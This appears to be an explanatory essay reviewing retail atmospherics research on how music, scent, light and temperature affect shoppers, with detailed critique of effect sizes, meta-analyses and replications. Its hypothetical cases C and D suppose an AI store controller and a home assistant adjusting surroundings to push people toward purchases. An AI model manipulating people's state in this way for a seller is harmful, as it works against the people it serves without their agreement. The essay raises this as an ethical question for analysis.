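# When ambient cues from AI-controlled devices become manipulation

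## What ambient cues are and why control by AI raises a question

An ambient cue is a background feature of a place, such as music, scent, light, colour or temperature, that people sense without having to focus on it. Shops, restaurants and hotels choose these features partly to influence their customers, a practice called atmospherics, and researchers have run experiments since the 1960s to test whether the choice makes a difference. For most of that time, a manager picked the music or lighting and then left it alone. An AI system with access to sensors, lamps and speakers can detect who is in a room, change the room, measure what people do next and change it again. This raises the question of when such influence becomes manipulation, and the shop experiments are the obvious place to look for evidence.

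### What counts as an ambient cue

*Servicescapes* (Bitner, 1992) sorts the physical surroundings that a business controls into three groups. Ambient conditions are background characteristics such as temperature, lighting, noise, music and scent. Spatial layout is the arrangement of furniture and equipment. Signs, symbols and artifacts, such as an exit sign or the diplomas on an office wall, communicate something about the place.

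This makes it fairly easy to separate an ambient cue from a shop's other ways of influencing a sale. A poster announcing fresh bread is a message, which a shopper can believe, doubt or check by looking at the bread. A price is one of the terms of the deal. Shelf position is part of the layout and affects which goods a shopper sees first or reaches most easily. If the shop changes only the music, the bread, its place on the shelf and its price stay the same.

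Some cues are hard to classify as ambient or not. Bakeries commonly pump the smell of fresh cinnamon rolls into the walkways of shopping malls, as Bitner noted, and the smell is also fairly good evidence that there are cinnamon rolls nearby. Roschk, Loureiro and Breitsohl (2017), in *Calibrating 30 Years of Experimental Research*, reserve the term "ambient scent" for a scent that comes from no particular object, which helps, though the bakery remains a hard case. Colour is also hard to classify. Li, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Shopping festival atmospherics of China's singles day shopping festival and participants' perception*, recount a 1994 scheme that put colour under design, with layout and wall coverings, and put music, lighting and smell under ambient factors. One reason to count colour as ambient anyway is that it has become easy to change. Milliman and Fugate (1993), in *Atmospherics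 as an Emerging Influence in the Design of Exchange Environments*, used wall paint as their example of a static feature and background music as their example of a dynamic one, but programmable coloured lamps can now change a wall's colour as quickly as the music changes.

People can notice an ambient cue, such as music in a shop, if they pay attention to it, whereas a subliminal cue is too weak or too brief to perceive consciously. But people often don't notice how an ambient cue influences them. A shopper may be able to name the song that is playing without knowing that it is slowing them down.

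### Where the field came from

Researchers were testing the effects of music and shelf space on buying by the early 1960s. Smith and Curnow (1966), *"Arousal Hypothesis" and the Effects of Music on Purchasing Behavior*, is an early field experiment, in which researchers vary a cue in a real setting and record what people do. They tested the hypothesis's prediction that a certain amount of noise makes people more active. They varied the music from loud to soft over eight sessions in two large supermarkets, with a sample of 1,100, and balanced the order of the sessions so that order could not explain the result. Shoppers spent significantly less time in the store when the music was loud, but neither sales nor customers' reported satisfaction differed significantly.

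The volume changed how long people stayed, but the test detected no change in how much they spent. With only eight sessions, Smith and Curnow could easily have missed a modest change in sales. Still, a cue can visibly change how people move around a shop without benefiting the owner much.

Thirty years later Herrington (1996), in *Effects of Music in Service Environments*, ran another controlled study in a supermarket and found no observable effect of volume or tempo. Shoppers' musical preferences, however, did influence how much time and money they spent. No single playlist suits everybody, but a system that can find out who is in the shop could choose music to match their preferences.

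Results in this field often conflict like this, and the number of variables makes the disagreements slow to resolve. McGrath, Aronow and Shotwell (2016), in *Chocolate Scents and Product Sales*, point out that an earlier review listed 57 categories of atmospheric variable, each of which can take countless values. Researchers can always look for a new effect, so they rarely repeat an old experiment. A striking result about a scent or a song therefore deserves some suspicion until someone else has replicated it.

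The word "atmospherics" comes from the marketing scholar Philip Kotler. In *Atmospherics as a Marketing Tool*, Kotler (1973) argued that buyers respond to the product and everything that comes with it, including the place where they buy it. He defined atmospherics as "the conscious designing of space to create certain effects in buyers", a passage he quotes again in *Be a Destination*. He meant emotional effects, intended to make a purchase more likely. Kotler also distinguished the atmosphere a designer intends from the one a customer perceives, as when a shop meant to be lively seems noisy to customers.

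### The stimulus-organism-response model

At about the same time, environmental psychologists supplied a theory that marketing researchers soon borrowed, the stimulus-organism-response model. In this model, surroundings change a person's feelings or thoughts, and these change behaviour, whereas older behavioural psychology linked a stimulus directly to a response. The version in *An Approach to Environmental Psychology* (Mehrabian and Russell, 1974) places three basic emotional responses between surroundings and behaviour: pleasure, arousal and dominance.

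Pleasure is how enjoyable a place feels, and arousal is how stimulating it feels. Together they predict whether people approach a place (stay, explore, spend money, come back) or avoid it. As Bitner summarises the research, people tend to approach pleasant places, and they like arousing ones too unless those places are also unpleasant. An unpleasant place that is highly stimulating, with a lot of noise and confusion, drives people away more than a dull unpleasant place does. On this account, quiet, slow music in a shop (the stimulus) might lower a shopper's arousal (the organism), and the shopper might then walk more slowly past the shelves (the response), though either step can fail on its own.

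Dominance is the feeling of controlling a situation rather than being controlled by it. Later shop research mostly dropped it and kept the other two dimensions. That is a little unfortunate, because dominance is the dimension closest to the worry about AI. Still, measuring it would not settle whether someone is being manipulated, since a person can feel entirely in charge of a room while a seller's software adjusts it against their interests.

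Bitner widened the model to include beliefs and bodily responses as well as emotions. In one of her examples, expensive office furniture may lead a client to believe that a lawyer is successful, which the client could check by asking how many cases the lawyer has won. In another, a hard seat in a fast-food restaurant makes diners uncomfortable without giving them any belief, and most people leave within a predictable time, whether or not they notice why.

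### How researchers measure the strength of a cue

Experiments measure outcomes in different units, such as minutes, dollars, or ratings on a seven-point scale, so researchers convert each result into an effect size to compare them. *Calculating and Reporting Effect Sizes to Facilitate Cumulative Science* (Lakens, 2013) explains the two kinds that matter most for this literature.

The measure d is the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary around their average. If d is 0.5, the averages differ by half a standard deviation. The measure r is a correlation, here between the presence of the cue and the outcome. It is 0 when there is no link and 1 or −1 when the link is perfect. The square of r is the share of the variation in the outcome that is associated with the cue, so an r of 0.5 corresponds to 25% of the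 variation.

For two large groups of equal size, r converts to d like this:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

When r is small, the square root of 1 − r² is close to 1, so d is roughly twice r. For example, Roschk and colleagues calculated an average r of 0.130 between the presence of music and what they call behavioural intentions, a category that mixes stated plans to buy or return with actual spending. The square of 0.130 is 0.0169, the square root of 0.9831 is about 0.99, and d is 0.26.

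People with music score about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than people without it (d = 0.26), and music is associated with less than 2% of the variation in scores. Lakens also describes how to convert d into the chance that a random person from the group with music scores higher than a random person from the group without it. If scores follow the usual bell curve, that chance is about 57%, where 50% would mean the music had no effect. For scent, an r of 0.054 gives a d of 0.11 and a chance of about 53%.

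An effect size d is measured in standard deviations, so its value in dollars depends on how much spending varies between shoppers. If the standard deviation is $20, a d of 0.26 means about $5 more per shopper. If it is $5, the same d means about $1.30.

Researchers often label a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, following benchmarks by the psychologist Jacob Cohen. Lakens considers these labels arbitrary, and they are inconsistent with Cohen's labels for r, since an r of 0.5 also counts as large but converts to a d of 1.15. More persuasively, he argues that a "small" effect can have large consequences. An intervention that reliably reduced suicides with a d of 0.1 would be well worth having. Whether a small effect on shoppers matters depends on what it makes them do and how many there are.

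### Persuasion and manipulation

Roughly, persuasion gives a person something to weigh, such as an argument, a price comparison or a cheese sample, while manipulation influences them in a way that does not respect their capacity to choose. Philosophers disagree about exactly how to distinguish the two.

Ambient cues look suspicious on this contrast because they usually give people nothing to weigh. Milliman and Fugate, writing for marketers, said that the consumer does not have to be aware of the influence. They compared some atmospheric features to music therapy, which, according to a source they quote, "does not need to appeal to reason or judgment". An article in The Conversation reports the popular worry that shop music makes people buy things they "didn't even realise they wanted".

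But a lack of reasons isn't enough to make an influence manipulative. Every room has some temperature and some level of light. A shopkeeper who heats the shop in January affects how long people stay without giving them an argument for staying, and does nothing wrong. Being unwelcome isn't enough either. Bitner mentions a convenience store whose owners played "elevator music" to drive away young people they thought were bad for its image. The young people presumably disliked the music, and they may well have understood why the owners played it. One can find this unfriendly without thinking that it manipulated anyone.

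### Four cases

Four cases cover most of the ground between the heated shop and the thing people fear.

- Case A: a supermarket plays slow music to everyone.
- Case B: a wine display plays French music to sell French wine.
- Case C: a store system chooses light and scent from data on the shoppers present, in order to raise their spending.
- Case D: a seller pays for a home assistant to dim and warm a room before it suggests a purchase.

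Cases A and B have real counterparts, since researchers have tried both kinds of music in working shops. Cases C and D are hypothetical.

In case A, everyone hears the same music, and the manager may never learn whether it worked. Case B adds congruence, the fit between a cue and the product or place it accompanies. For example, French music goes with some of the bottles but not others. Congruence makes the influence more specific and perhaps easier to spot.

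Case C involves an adaptive controller, a system that senses people, changes their surroundings, measures the result and adjusts towards a set goal. Bitner warned that people respond to the whole configuration of a place, so the effect of any single feature is hard to forecast. That is a serious obstacle for a designer who has to choose the paint in advance. An adaptive controller needs forecasts less because it can try a combination and check the sales figures.

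Case D takes place in a home, where people don't expect to be sold things and can't simply leave for another shop. It also combines a message suggesting a purchase, which the person can weigh, with a dimmer, warmer room meant to affect their state while they weigh it.

Each case raises three questions, and answering one does not settle the others. The first is how large the effect is. If slow music does nothing to spending, case A is mostly a question of taste, while a tiny effect in case C could still add up over millions of visits. The second is whether the cue works without reflection. A reflective choice is one that a person makes by weighing considerations they could state and reconsider. Someone who hears the French music, remembers a holiday and decides that a Burgundy would be nice tonight may well be making a reflective choice, while someone who picks up the same bottle with no idea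 why probably isn't. The third is who agreed to the cue. A person who programs their own lamps to dim at nine gets much the same light as the person in case D, but has nothing to complain about. The shoppers in case A never agreed to the tempo of the music, though they chose to enter the shop and are free to leave.

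## How music, scent, light and temperature could change what people do

In the stimulus-organism-response model, a cue affects behaviour only by first changing something in the person. Researchers have proposed five main candidates for this change.

| Pathway | What goes in | What may change in the person | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Slow or fast music | Speed of walking or eating | A longer visit, with more goods seen |
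| Mood | Pleasant music or scent | How good the person feels | A kinder judgement of the shop and its goods |
| Association | A cue with a familiar meaning, such as French music | Which ideas come to mind | A choice that matches the idea |
| Signal of quality | Soft light, classical music | What the person expects of the goods or service | Willingness to pay more |
| Bodily effect | Light, loudness, temperature | Alertness, relaxation or comfort | Different food choices, or an earlier exit |

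These pathways differ in whether they give the shopper information about the goods. A signal of quality does, though the information may be misleading. Changes of pace and bodily effects alter the shopper's state without providing any information. Mood is also a state, but people can mistake it for information. An association reminds shoppers of a product without giving them a reason to buy it.

Most experimenters record only which music was playing and how much money the shop took. This is weak evidence for any particular pathway, since several could produce the same takings. Also measuring the step between the music and the spending, for example by timing the shoppers, gives stronger evidence. Blocking that step to see whether the effect disappears gives stronger evidence still, but few researchers have tried it.

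### Pace

Slow music may increase sales because shoppers who move more slowly see more of the shelves and buy more as a result. The best-known evidence is an experiment Ronald Milliman reported in 1982, in which one supermarket played slow music, fast music or no music over nine weeks. Shoppers moved significantly more slowly with the slow music than with the fast. According to Knoferle, Spangenberg and colleagues (2011), in *It is all in the mix*, average gross sales were 38.2% higher with the slow music.

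That would be a very large effect for a change of playlist. It also comes from comparing slow music with fast music, so it doesn't show what would happen if a silent shop started playing music. *The Effects of Background Music on Consumer Behavior* reports that shoppers' pace with slow music did not differ significantly from their pace with no music. Perhaps the fast music made shoppers walk faster and the slow music had very little effect.

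Milliman's second experiment, in 1986, took place in a restaurant on Fridays and Saturdays over eight weeks. Diners took 56 minutes over their meal with slow music and 45 with fast, according to the website Changing Minds. They spent about the same on food but more on drinks when the music was slow, probably because people who linger are more likely to order another drink than a second main course. But the waiters also served the food faster when the music was fast, so some of the eleven-minute difference may have come from quicker service rather than the music's direct effect on diners.

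Knoferle and colleagues tried to repeat the supermarket result in three Swiss department stores in 2010. They sorted pop and rock songs by tempo and by whether the key was major, which Western listeners tend to hear as happy, or minor, which they tend to hear as sad. The slow playlists averaged about 84 beats per minute and the fast ones about 160. When the songs were in a minor key, sales were 12% higher with slow music than with fast music, but tempo made almost no difference when the songs were in a major key.

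This is hard to explain by pace alone. If slow music works by making people walk more slowly, a slow song in a major key should work too. Knoferle and colleagues suggest that people enjoy the usual combinations (slow with minor, fast with major) and spend more when they enjoy the music, but that fast music also hurries them out of the shop. They also mention research in which sad people spend more. They didn't measure pace or mood, so either explanation could be right.

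The major-key result is also less certain than it looks. The experiment ran for only twelve days, three for each playlist, and all three stores played the same playlist on any given day. Sales also fell over the four weeks, and after adjustment they were about 21% lower in the fourth week than in the first. Before the researchers adjusted for week, weekday and weather, their figures imply that slow music sold about 4% more even in a major key, and about 8% more in a minor one. The adjustment was reasonable, but with only three days per playlist, one unusual Saturday could change the result. Their 12% is still easier to believe than Milliman's 38%, partly because he did not report adjusting for factors such as weather.

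Music tempo can change how long restaurant diners stay without changing how much they spend. Malcman, Azar and colleagues (2024) observed 282 tables at an Italian restaurant in Tel Aviv for *How Does Background Music Affect Dining Duration, Tips and Bill Amounts*. Parties stayed an average of 80 minutes with slow music, 69 with the restaurant's usual mix and 57 with fast music. Despite these large differences in duration, the bills did not differ.

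Parties that stayed longer had bigger bills, but people who want dessert stay to eat it, and keeping diners at the table doesn't make them want dessert. The link between longer stays and bigger bills is probably why it seems so plausible that slow music raises spending by keeping people there longer. A restaurant with a queue outside would do better with fast music, which frees the tables sooner.

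*The effect of tempo of background music on duration of stay*, a master's thesis (Down, 2009), compared slow and fast music in a bar. Customers did not stay significantly longer with slow music, but the bar made a larger share of the day's sales while it was playing. Down had only five three-hour sessions for each tempo, so the difference in sales could easily be chance. If it isn't, something other than longer stays increased sales.

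There is more direct evidence that a beat can slow the body. In *Greater Numbers of Chews and Bites and Slow External Rhythmic Stimulation Prolong Meal Duration in Healthy Subjects*, researchers set a metronome to 40 beats per minute, about half the normal chewing rate. Participants chewed more slowly and took longer to finish their meal. A beat at twice the normal rate sped up their chewing only slightly. However, a metronome is more insistent than background music.

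It remains doubtful whether music that keeps shoppers in a store longer also makes them spend more. Herrington found no effect of tempo in a supermarket, and *Background Music in Retail* (Krywuczky, Verlegh and Kocaman, 2025) found none on overall sales in 140 shops. *The Effects of Music as an Atmospheric Variable on Consumer Behaviour* (Burghelea, Plaias and El-Murad, 2015) reports that Herrington and his co-author Capella suspected shoppers in the earlier experiments had simply liked some of the music better.

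The tempo itself gives shoppers no information, but those who slow down may notice something on the shelves that they had forgotten they needed. Case A, the supermarket that plays slow music to everyone, could therefore leave some shoppers better informed and only delay others.

### Mood

Suppose someone in a furniture shop is deciding how much they like a sofa. They notice that they feel good and conclude that they like it, but some of that feeling came from the shop's music. On this account, the cue changes how a person feels, and the person then mistakes that feeling for a fact about the product.

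Burghelea and colleagues report that North and Hargreaves found diners in a student cafeteria liked the place more when they liked the music. That fits the theory, though diners who arrived in a good mood might have liked both anyway. In a shopping mall, Dubé and Morin found that pleasure in the music affected people's opinion of a store indirectly, through their attitudes to the surroundings and the sales staff. This looks like the same mistake with an extra step, since changing the music doesn't make the staff any better at their jobs.

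There is weaker evidence that people's feelings about music carry over to a product. In a well-known 1982 experiment, Gerald Gorn paired pens of different colours with music that people liked or disliked, and participants tended to choose the pen paired with music they liked. The music accompanied an advertisement rather than playing in the background of a shop, but the proposed mechanism is the same. FORRT's *The Effects of Music in Advertising on Choice Behavior*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two later attempts by Vermeulen and colleagues to replicate the result. In the first, the researchers combined three studies and found no effect. In the second, they found a weak effect for products that people choose without much thought and none for products they care about more.

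It isn't clear which mood a seller should want. Knoferle and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's intentions to buy rose after sad music and fell after happy music. If good and bad moods can both increase spending, the mood pathway can explain almost any result after the fact. To test it, a researcher has to name the mood in advance and check that shoppers were in it.

Signals from the nose can reach brain areas involved in emotion without first passing through the thalamus, the relay for the other senses. This gives some support to marketers' frequent claim that smell has "direct access" to emotion, but a short route doesn't necessarily mean a strong influence. In the averages that Roschk and colleagues calculated for shops, the correlation for scent was less than half the one for music.

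The effect of a scent also seems to depend on what people take it to mean. Burghelea and colleagues describe an experiment in a mock shop in which Spangenberg and colleagues combined a Christmas scent with Christmas music. People rated the shop more highly with both than with the music alone. The lesson for managers was that one cue is better than two that clash. If scent acted directly on emotion, its effect shouldn't depend on which music is playing.

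### Association

A cue can also bring a related idea to mind. The usual explanation for case B is that French music makes a shopper think of France, and then of French wine.

In *The influence of background music on shopping behavior*, Areni and Kim (1993) varied the music in a wine store in a large American city over two months. Customers spent more with classical music than with Top 40 hits because they bought more expensive wine, not a larger amount. Areni and Kim explained this by congruence, meaning that classical music fits the idea of fine wine and so helped persuade people to buy it.

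The detail about price counts against some of the other pathways. If the music had worked by slowing people down, they would probably have stayed longer and perhaps bought more bottles, but Pham reports that the classical music had no significant effect on time in the store. A general good mood should also have increased the number of bottles, or at least there is no obvious reason why it would affect only the price. Still, Areni and Kim inferred the association from what people bought and did not directly measure what came to mind.

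*Background Music Influences Buying Behavior*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a more direct laboratory test of this association, in which music prompted ideas that affected how much students would pay for products. Students who had five seconds to name a price offered more than students who had a minute. People with more time may also consider other things, such as what they can afford. This suggests that association works less by informing people than by bringing one idea to mind before others.

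In a real shop, other ideas, such as a plan to buy a Rioja, may influence shoppers more than the music does. *In-store selection of wine* (2003) observed 435 visitors to a wine store while it played music typical of particular countries, and found no significant effect on which wines people chose.

Associations can also work in unexpected directions, so a designer who relies on the obvious one may wrongly predict a scent's effect. A review by Karpyn, McCallops and colleagues (2020), *Improving Consumption and Purchases of Healthier Foods in Retail Environments*, includes a supermarket experiment in which the smell of chocolate chip cookies led shoppers to buy more healthy food and less unhealthy food. Perhaps the smell satisfied some of the craving.

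Colour has a similar problem. Szocs, Abell and colleagues, in *Contextual effects of color on food choices*, point out that red on a nutrition label or a plate puts people off unhealthy food. In their research, though, red restaurant walls encouraged indulgence, possibly because many fast-food chains use red. The meaning of a colour depends on where people have seen it before, so red does not reliably make people eat more.

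### Signals of quality

Some things, like a restaurant meal, are hard to judge before paying for them. Diners can't taste the food before ordering, so they may judge the kitchen by the room. *Effects of Rural Restaurants’ Outdoor Dining Environment Dimensions on Customers’ Satisfaction* gives the example of lighting: bright light in a fast-food restaurant could signal quick service and low prices, while soft, warm light could signal more service and higher prices. Diners who rely on these cues will often be right about the restaurant.

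Surroundings could change what people do by changing what they expect, and researchers can ask people about their expectations. In a laboratory experiment described by Burghelea and colleagues, Baker, Grewal and Parasuraman combined classical music with soft lighting, and Top 40 music with bright lighting. People expected better merchandise and service with the classical music and soft lighting. This is direct evidence that surroundings can change expectations, but not that people then buy more. Because the music and lighting changed together, the experiment also doesn't show which of them mattered.

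Another experiment by North and Hargreaves, in a cafeteria, came a little closer to measuring spending. Customers said they would pay 20.5% more for items on the menu with classical music than with no music, according to Down. Pham adds that they would pay about as much with pop music, which should have done worse if classical music worked by making the cafeteria seem upmarket. Customers also only said what they would pay, and didn't have to pay it.

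A signal of quality can also put customers off. Pham retells Kotler's story about a bakery whose elegant design suggested expensive pastries. People in the neighbourhood wanted somewhere to buy bread every day, and the shop looked too expensive for that. The design changed their expectations, as a designer might intend, but it hurt business.

This pathway has the best claim of the five to giving people information, but the quality of that information varies. The furniture in Bitner's law office is some evidence of success, because an unsuccessful lawyer would struggle to pay for it. But a classical playlist costs about as much as a pop one, so a bad restaurant can use it as easily as a good one. Customers should infer less from a signal the cheaper it is to produce, though they may not adjust for this.

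Areni and Kim's result fits this pathway too. Classical music may have brought expensive wine to mind, or it may have led customers to believe that the shop's expensive wine was worth the money. In the second case, they had a reason for their choice, though not a very good one.

### Alertness, relaxation and comfort

The last pathway is physical. Loud music can excite people and soft music can relax them, whatever the music means to them, and this may affect what they choose to eat.

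Dipayan Biswas and colleagues tested this in *Sounds like a healthy retail atmospheric strategy* (2019). Over several days, they played various genres of music in a Stockholm café at either 55 or 70 decibels (Medical Xpress, 2018). The louder setting has about 32 times the sound power and sounds roughly three times as loud. They classed each menu item as healthy, unhealthy or neutral (such as coffee and tea). About 20% more customers ordered something unhealthy when the music was loud.

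Biswas and colleagues then tried the same thing in a Swedish supermarket. Shoppers bought more junk food and red meat when the music played at 70 decibels, and more fruit and vegetables at 55, according to MDLinx's *The unexpected link between music and food consumption*. The researchers also ran five laboratory studies, and concluded that soft music leads to healthier choices by relaxing people, while loud music leads to less healthy ones by exciting them. Soft music also led to healthier choices than silence, so the effect can't just be due to noise worsening people's diets.

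This is some of the better evidence that music can affect choices by changing a person's state. The volume of a song gives no information about a salad, and the researchers found the effect in two real settings and also examined the step between the volume and the choice of food. But the café data cover a limited number of customers over a few days, so an independent repeat would be more useful than another laboratory study.

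Fast music can excite people too. *The effects of background music tempo on consumer variety-seeking behavior* reports that people made more varied choices with fast music than with slow. A control group showed that the fast music was responsible and that slow music made little difference. Without that group, the researchers might have concluded that slow music makes people stick to what they know. They then ran an experiment with 136 undergraduates to test how fast music led to more varied choices, and found that it did so by increasing arousal.

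Researchers have gone further with light by testing a possible reason for its effect. Biswas, Szocs and colleagues (2017), in *Shining Light on Atmospherics*, proposed that dim light makes people less alert, which leads them to choose less healthy food. Nutrition Insight's *Bright Lighting Encourages Healthy Food Choices* reports that diners in dimly lit rooms ordered 39% more calories. In follow-up studies, the researchers made some people in dim rooms more alert, either with a prompt to be alert or with a placebo they believed was caffeine. These people chose healthy food as often as people in bright rooms did.

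Most of the other pathways lack this kind of evidence. If dim light affected food choices only by making a restaurant seem fancy, for example, a fake dose of caffeine should make no difference. *The Effects of Ambient Light on Consumer Product Choices* offers a rival explanation, that people feel less inhibited in the dark. The evidence doesn't rule this out, because a reminder to be alert might also remind people to behave themselves.

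The link between light and alertness is also uncertain. In *Temporal Dynamics of Subjective and Objective Alertness During Exposure to Bright Light*, researchers exposed 20 adults to either bright light or ordinary office light for five hours in the afternoon. Bright light changed their brain activity in a way that suggested higher arousal, but they did not feel significantly less sleepy or do better on a test of attention. This suggests that dimming the lights a little may not make much difference to how alert people are, but it doesn't refute the food experiments, because office light is much brighter than a candlelit restaurant.

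Another reason to want other researchers to repeat the light experiments is that one of the co-authors was Brian Wansink, a food researcher at Cornell University. In 2018, Cornell found that he had committed academic misconduct in his research, and journals have retracted more than a dozen of his papers. He was not involved in the loudness experiments, so they are the safer example.

In case D, the home assistant warms the room before it suggests a purchase. This might keep someone there long enough to hear the offer, since people tend to leave a room that is too cold or too hot. A stronger claim is that physical warmth makes people feel more warmly towards others. In 2008 the psychologists Lawrence Williams and John Bargh reported that people who had briefly held a cup of hot coffee judged a stranger to have a warmer personality than people who had held an iced coffee did. Christopher Chabris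 and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger sample in 2019 and found no such effect. There is therefore little reason to think that turning up the heating would make someone trust the seller.

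## How large the effects are

Estimates of how much an ambient cue changes spending range from no change to nearly doubling it. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, put the average effect at the small end of that range. Even this average is probably too high, because experiments that find no effect are less likely to be published. Most of the larger trials are compatible with a small effect, but few are precise enough to tell a small effect from none.

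### The average across experiments

Roschk and colleagues combined 66 studies from 1982 to 2016, with 15,621 participants. Their measure closest to sales is behavioural intentions, which mixes actual spending with stated plans.

| Cue | Samples (people) | r, with 95% interval | d, with 95% interval | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music rather than none | 19 (3,116) | 0.130 (0.078 to 0.181) | 0.26 (0.16 to 0.37) | 1.7% |
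| Scent rather than none | 21 (5,280) | 0.054 (0.013 to 0.094) | 0.11 (0.03 to 0.19) | 0.3% |
| Warm rather than cool colours | 7 (1,225) | −0.057 (−0.190 to 0.076) | −0.11 (−0.39 to 0.15) | 0.3% |

A 95% confidence interval is roughly the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. The interval for scent barely excludes zero. The interval for colour includes zero, so these experiments don't show whether warm or cool colours sell more.

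Music and scent had larger effects on people's satisfaction with the place (r = 0.226 for music and 0.183 for scent). Making people like a shop seems easier than making them spend more in it.

The effects also varied widely between experiments. The correlations ranged from −0.059 to 0.395 for music and −0.154 to 0.458 for scent. Small samples would produce some of this spread by chance. After a rough allowance for that, the true correlation in a new shop could plausibly be anywhere from −0.04 to 0.30 for music and −0.08 to 0.19 for scent. A manager who starts playing music will probably sell a little more, but might sell slightly less.

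Music was more strongly linked to behavioural intentions in services, such as restaurants, than in shops (0.200 against 0.112), perhaps because diners judge the food by the room. Roschk and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments in real places and experiments in imagined or simulated ones. If anything, music seemed to have a stronger effect in real places, which suggests that these effects aren't limited to laboratory experiments.

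Scent appeared to have a much larger effect in services than in shops (0.342 against 0.041), but the services figure comes from only two samples. These are probably two experiments Nicolas Guéguen co-authored, one in a restaurant and one in a florist's shop. Critics have questioned his results for years, and Retraction Watch's *Five studies from “Bust Size and Hitchhiking” author retracted* (2025) reports that a journal retracted five of his papers about women's appearance and attractiveness. His university cleared him of wrongdoing in 2019, and none of the five papers concerned scent. Still, it would be unwise to rely on the 0.342 until other researchers find a similar effect.

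In a later meta-analysis, *Delivering an Optimal In-Store Shopping Experience with Scent*, Roschk and Hosseinpour predict that a pleasant scent raises spending by 3% on average and by 23% in the most favourable conditions. These conditions include a familiar scent with a single aroma that fits the shop, a service business and mostly female customers. Few shops meet all of them at once. Roschk and Hosseinpour add that scent can reduce spending. In a University of Klagenfurt press release, Roschk called the results of the underlying studies "equivocal".

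Other meta-analyses had similar results. *Setting the tone with the tune* (2006) found small-to-moderate effects of music across 32 studies. *A meta-analytic comparison of scent effect between retailing and hospitality* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that scent affected behaviour in both sectors, but more in hospitality. The meta-analyses probably share many of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. If those experiments exaggerate the effects, the meta-analyses will too.

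### Results that stay in the drawer

Publication bias can make a scent seem to work when it doesn't. Suppose twenty researchers test a scent that does nothing. By chance, one of them may well find a statistically significant difference, meaning one so large that it would be unusual if the scent had no effect. If only that researcher publishes, anyone who reads the journals will conclude that the scent works.

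Roschk and colleagues checked for publication bias with a "fail-safe N", the number of unpublished experiments with no effect that it would take to make the average effect non-significant. By a common rule of thumb, this number should be at least five times the number of published results, plus ten. Music passed easily, with 314 against a required 105, and scent passed narrowly, with 129 against a required 115.

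This check is weak, mainly because it tests whether the average differs from zero, not how large it is. The averages for music and scent could both pass it and still be twice their true size. It would take only 19 unpublished experiments of typical size that found no effect to halve the correlation for music, from 0.130 to 0.065, and 21 to halve the one for scent, from 0.054 to 0.027.

The fail-safe N also depends on the assumption that the missing experiments found no effect on average. Researchers who want positive results would be especially likely to leave an experiment unpublished if music reduced sales, and fewer experiments like that are needed to lower the average than experiments that found no effect. The check doesn't account for researchers who measure several outcomes and report only the best one. Roschk and colleagues included only two unpublished papers and did not estimate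 the average corrected for bias, so it is hard to say how much lower it should be.

In an experiment with 20 people in each of two groups, a difference has to reach a d of about 0.64 to be statistically significant, which is nearly six times the average effect for scent. If the true effect is close to that average, any significant result from an experiment this small will overestimate it.

An experiment by de Groot (2021), in *Smells in Sustainable Environments*, probably overstates the effect of scent on spending. Customers in a second-hand clothes shop in Utrecht spent almost twice as much when it smelled of fresh linen as when it had its normal smell or an equally pleasant scent of vanilla and sandalwood. Neither the customers nor the people collecting the data knew which scent was in use, and the second scent helped to separate the effect of pleasantness from that of the idea of clean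 clothes. But only 57 people took part, split between three conditions, and a near-doubling of spending from a change of smell is very hard to believe. All of them had already bought something, so the experiment can't show whether the scent turned more visitors into buyers.

Replications have also gone badly in sensory marketing, the wider study of how sights, sounds, smells and textures affect consumers. In 2022, two researchers repeated ten influential experiments online with 823 Japanese participants, and only two of the findings held up. Both concerned the sounds of brand names, such as whether people prefer certain vowels in the name of a hammer. The other eight included tests of logos, product colours and pictures on packages. Some findings may have failed because the language and the participants were different. The result is a reason to distrust striking findings from this field in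 general, but it provides little evidence about whether shop music works, because none of the ten experiments involved music, scent or lighting in a real place.

### Larger trials of music

The best protection against these problems is a trial large enough to be worth publishing whatever it finds. Krywuczky and colleagues ran one in all 140 Dutch stores of a beauty retailer for six weeks in 2024. Half the stores played slow music and half played fast music, from playlists that differed only in tempo. The researchers first matched the two groups by store type and sales in the same weeks of the previous year.

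Average weekly turnover was 7.3 points lower with slow music, on an index that the retailer used to keep its real sales confidential. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth by chance, was 17.1. An approximate 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

−7.3 ± 1.96 × 17.1 = −41 to +26

The busiest type of store sold very roughly 500 points a week, and the other types about 200. A rise of 26 points would therefore be about 5% in a busy store and 13% in the others. Milliman's 38% would be at least 76 points, far outside the interval, so the trial is good evidence against an effect of that size in shops like these. But a rise of 3% would be only 6 to 15 points, which is consistent with the data. The finding of "no significant effect" therefore doesn't rule out an effect of a few percent, because the researchers could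 not detect one that small.

A second analysis, which compared how sales changed over time in the two groups, gave an estimate of −25.1 with a standard error of 21.1. This estimate is less favorable to slow music than the first, but it is also compatible with no effect.

The imprecision is a little surprising for a study of 140 stores. One reason may be that, after adjusting for store type, the previous year's sales barely predicted sales during the experiment. Stores that do well one spring usually do well the next, so it would be useful to know what was different here.

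Slow music seemed to increase sales to members of the retailer's loyalty programme by 3.6 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 6.4). Krywuczky and colleagues had predicted a stronger effect on loyal customers, who visit more often and hear more of the music, so the result is more credible than if they had not predicted it.

But it was a second outcome, and the more outcomes researchers test, the more likely they are to find a difference by luck. They also analysed spending per customer and the number of new memberships, and left out those results to save space. With four independent outcomes and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. A standard correction for four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125, and the p-value for members was 0.013. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the music did nothing.)

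It also isn't clear what the member figure measures. The paper describes it as sales to members, yet it was higher in the types of store that sold less than half as much overall. That would make sense if it were the members' share of sales, but then slow music could have raised it by discouraging other customers from buying, which wouldn't benefit a retailer.

Carl-Philip Ahlbom and colleagues compared music with silence in *Understanding How Music Influences Shopping on Weekdays and Weekends* (2022), whereas Krywuczky and colleagues had no silent stores. According to Kanebridge News' *Shopping During the Week?*, three supermarkets in Stockholm switched between popular songs, elevator music and no music over three weeks, with about 150,000 customers in total. The University of Bath's *In-store music makes supermarket shoppers spend more* (2023) reports that spending from Monday to Thursday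 was more than 10% higher with music. The kind of music made no difference, and music had no significant effect at weekends.

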